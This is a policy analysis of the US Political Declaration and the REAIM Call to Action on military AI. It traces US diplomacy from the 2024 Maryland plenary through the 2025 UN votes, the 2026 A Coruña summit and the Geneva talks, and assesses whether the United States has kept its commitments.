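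The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense, 46 of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were putting the measures into practice, and Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. Delegates repeatedly discussed unintended bias and the danger that it could lead a system to misidentify civilians.

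They divided the work among three groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H to J).
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took care, auditability and training (E to G).
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B to D).

The Pentagon's Madeline Mortelmans said it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The groups were to report to a second plenary in 2025, but the process stopped after that year's change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

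### The Declaration and the Call to Action compared

The American text is more precise about what armed forces should do, while the Dutch and South Korean hosts won the endorsement of China.

| | Call to Action | Political Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The summit's hosts, after consulting states | The United States, which revised it with other states |
| Scope | AI in the military domain, undefined; also addresses companies and universities | All military AI capabilities, with a broad working definition of AI; addresses states |
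| Human role | Humans remain responsible and accountable; appropriate human oversight | A responsible human chain of command; trained personnel who exercise appropriate care |
| Law | International law in general | Names international humanitarian law; suggests legal reviews |
| Testing | A warning against adopting AI without sufficient testing | Testing for defined uses throughout a system's life |
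| Follow-up | Continued dialogue; no reporting | Release of appropriate information; continued discussions among endorsing states |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

Neither text requires a human to approve each attack.

### Criticism and the American reply

Campaigners attacked the Declaration on the day it appeared. Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. Gizmodo (2023) also quoted Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who wrote that this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations" and urged the United States to help negotiate new law. In Geneva the following month, Human Rights Watch (2023) called for a treaty banning weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control, neither of which the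 Declaration bans.

Stop Killer Robots added that the Declaration was a step backwards from the position the United States had taken at the UN. This criticism has some merit, because the draft articles that the United States and its allies submitted to the expert group that March dealt with prohibited weapons, which the Declaration does not. But the submission also shows that the United States had not abandoned the Geneva talks in favor of the Declaration.

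The Arms Control Association's criticism was milder, describing the Declaration as a positive signal but an inadequate response. Its analyst Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". The November text commits its endorsers to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", so a state can endorse it and keep demanding a treaty, as Austria did. Austria led the oversight group and in 2024 sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

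Austria's example makes it hard to argue that endorsing the Declaration commits a state to the American side of the treaty debate. The Declaration could still hinder a treaty, as Jessica Dorsey warned the Call to Action might, and the clause cannot prevent that. Klare's objection is harder to answer, because an endorsing state decides for itself what information about its implementation is "appropriate" to release, and other governments may never learn whether it has carried out the measures.

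## How US conduct has matched the two texts since 2024

Outsiders cannot inspect how the Pentagon tests its software, so most evidence on whether the United States has kept its 2023 promises is diplomatic: the texts US officials have endorsed since, their votes at the UN, and the meetings they attended or skipped. This record fits both texts well until the end of 2024 but departs from them starting in 2025, after President Trump returned to office.

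### Seoul and the first UN resolution

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, which lists 20 actions on international security, responsible use and future governance. China had endorsed the Call to Action but declined to endorse the Blueprint. According to Just Security, it objected mainly to the language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed much the same principle, so China may have objected more to the setting than to the principle itself.

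The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. The United States voted in favour (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons and write a report.

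Only 31 states sent in views, whereas 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. In SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. The US attitude had changed by the time Guterres published the report in June 2025, which recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

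### The 2025 votes

The Political Declaration's endorsing states had planned a second plenary for 2025, but the process stopped before they could hold it. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* described the US effort as suspended despite considerable support among like-minded states. American officials do not appear to have given a public reason.

The United States continued some diplomacy on the subject by attending the CCW expert group, which met for ten days in 2025. Its delegates argued, much as the Biden administration had in 2023, that human judgment and control are useful guidance for complying with humanitarian law but not legal requirements in themselves. They also gave initial support to a Red Cross suggestion to keep autonomous weapons with non-lethal effects within the scope of the talks.

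At the UN in New York, the change was much sharper. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive. On 6 November the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, approved a follow-up resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted no both times, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China voted in favour.

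The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It expressed concern that the resolution would lead towards centralised control over the technology and over American troops, and argued that settling AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called the United States the "gold standard" in the use of AI, citing the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. But it added that the United States would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

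The resolution itself contains little that resembles centralised control. Its main practical step was an informal three-day meeting in Geneva, after which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would write a factual summary. The concern about where the meeting might lead is better founded, because Guterres had already recommended a dedicated process. But a UN working group could only make recommendations, and if states later used its work to negotiate a treaty, the United States could refuse to join.

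The Assembly adopted two related resolutions on the same day, and the United States opposed those as well:

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | US vote in 2024 | US vote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167, 5, 5 | Yes | No |
| Lethal autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164, 6, 7 | Yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command systems (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | No such resolution | No |

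Bruun and colleagues think the new administration probably explains part of the shift on autonomous weapons, along with geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording.

The nuclear vote is weaker evidence of a change. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, although they share the American promise of human control over nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated that promise in May 2026. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

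### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and permits "any lawful use" of AI with no further constraints.

The standard does not contradict the Political Declaration outright, because none of the declaration's ten measures bans a lawful use. Most concern how a state prepares a system and its operators. A military could in principle permit every lawful use and still test each one thoroughly.

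The conflict arises where the measures go beyond what the law requires. For example, a unit may want to use a targeting program in a city when engineers have tested it only in open country. Humanitarian law requires the commander to take precautions, which may or may not rule out using the program, but the Declaration calls for new tests first. If lawfulness is the only limit the department recognises, an officer short of time has little reason to wait for the tests.

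The latest confirmed version of Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but most decision-support software is covered only by the ethical principles. The congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow departmental guidelines, which is therefore more worrying for this software than for weapons.

A standard that refers only to the law also depends on how seriously the government takes the law. Just Security notes that the administration's National Defense Strategy dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and that Trump said he does not "need international law". It concludes that the administration has no interest in building international norms or in helping others put responsible AI into practice. That is a fair reading of the rhetoric, but it fits less well with the explanation of vote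 two months earlier, in which American diplomats cited the ethical principles with pride.

### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, postponed from September 2025. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action, on the closing day. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list on the Spanish foreign ministry's website, has 45. The United States and China are not on that list. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, as well as Austria and the Philippines, which had not endorsed the Call to Action.

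Most of the Pathways to Action has close counterparts in the Political Declaration. Its endorsers affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. They also agreed to share information on national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". According to RSIS, the Pathways leave out the Global Commission's proposals for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and for a permanent dialogue mechanism, so endorsing them did not require the United States to accept a new treaty or institution.

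The United States does not appear to have published a reason for staying out. Delegates and analysts offered several explanations, and none of them amounts to an American statement:

- Attendees told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.
- Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.
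- Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.
- RSIS pointed to transatlantic disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

Afina and Brekelmans were describing governments in general, and the attendees' remark applies at least as well to countries unsure about Washington as to Washington itself. The October 2025 statement about "other global bodies" is the closest thing to an official explanation, and officials may have counted REAIM among those bodies. But the Pathways to Action does not give any body control over AI, and a REAIM summit is the kind of engagement outside the UN that American diplomats had said in November they would welcome.

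### The Geneva exchanges

The United States also resisted discussion elsewhere in the UN system. Early in 2026 many states wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states, to draft recommendations on emerging technologies and international security. The United States opposed the agenda item, again on grounds of sovereignty. Because the commission works by consensus, it could then meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods.

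The United States did not attend the exchanges that resolution 80/58 had called for, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that speakers discussed targeting software and the danger that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. Their examples included the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the February to April air campaign. A US delegation could have explained how the United States tested Maven and trained its operators, or at least answered criticism. China used the US absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies.

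Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it attended and submitted a working paper. Its delegates accepted the idea of a multilateral dialogue as long as it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. They called REAIM "destructive" and proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue, knowing that the United States had just kept that body from meeting formally.

Most participants wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Just Security expects the current US administration to stay out of any such process. It suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since either could then block an outcome it opposed.

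Kenya announced at the Geneva meetings that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. In February, RSIS had doubted whether there would be another. Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role, so American participation in Nairobi remains possible.

### The autumn of 2026

The First Committee met again in October and November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to this session, and a similar number of states gave their support in earlier years. How the United States voted is unconfirmed, as is whether the committee decided anything about a working group for military AI.

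The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding, the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The Science Diplomat reported that month that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

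Activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the watered-down result to opposition from both. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia most. American resistance to a binding instrument predates the 2023 texts and does not contradict them. The conference decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the two further years of talks, but it let them go ahead.

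Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

Taken literally, such a promise would go further than both 2023 texts and Directive 3000.09. But if the decision to activate an autonomous weapon counts as human involvement, the promise would require little change in US policy. Without a written text, nobody outside the talks can tell which meaning the two leaders intended, or whether they intended the same one.

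### Whether the United States has kept its commitments

There appears to be no public record of the United States withdrawing its endorsement of the Call to Action or of the Political Declaration. The 2026 yearbook chapter by Bruun and colleagues still cites the Declaration on the State Department's website, which is only indirect evidence that the department has left it online. Leaving a page up takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of current policy, but it does mean that other governments can still hold the United States to the text.

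Voting against a UN resolution does not in itself break either commitment, nor does declining to endorse the Pathways to Action. Paragraph 17 of the Call to Action commits endorsers to continuing the global dialogue but names no forum for it, so US officials can argue that they are continuing it in forums they consider more suitable. They have some evidence, since the United States still takes part in the CCW talks, discusses military AI with China, and appears to have attended the A Coruña summit.

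This defence works only in part. The CCW talks cover only autonomous weapons, and a conversation between two presidents is not global. For military AI as a whole, the main forums outside the UN are REAIM, where the United States has become passive, and the Declaration's own meetings, which it has suspended. Its conduct in the Disarmament Commission is harder still to defend. There it kept other governments from holding a formal discussion that many of them wanted, which goes further than skipping a meeting. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 17, though the paragraph is too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

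The Political Declaration leaves less room for interpretation than the Call to Action. Its endorsers promised to continue discussions with one another, so talks in the CCW or with China, which never endorsed it, do not fulfil that promise. The United States wrote the text, recruited the other states and hosted their plenary, and the process stopped when it no longer convened them. The four states that helped lead the working groups could perhaps have continued without it, but they had not taken responsibility for the whole effort.

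By December 2026, more than two and a half years after the plenary in Maryland, the United States was, on any ordinary reading, not keeping this promise. American officials could reply that the Declaration sets no timetable and that a suspended process can resume, but that answer was more reasonable in the first months of a new administration.

The Declaration's endorsers also promised to support other efforts towards responsible use and to persuade other militaries to adopt the same measures. The administration does praise American practice abroad, but in its explanation of vote it presented that practice as a reason why the United States did not need the resolution.
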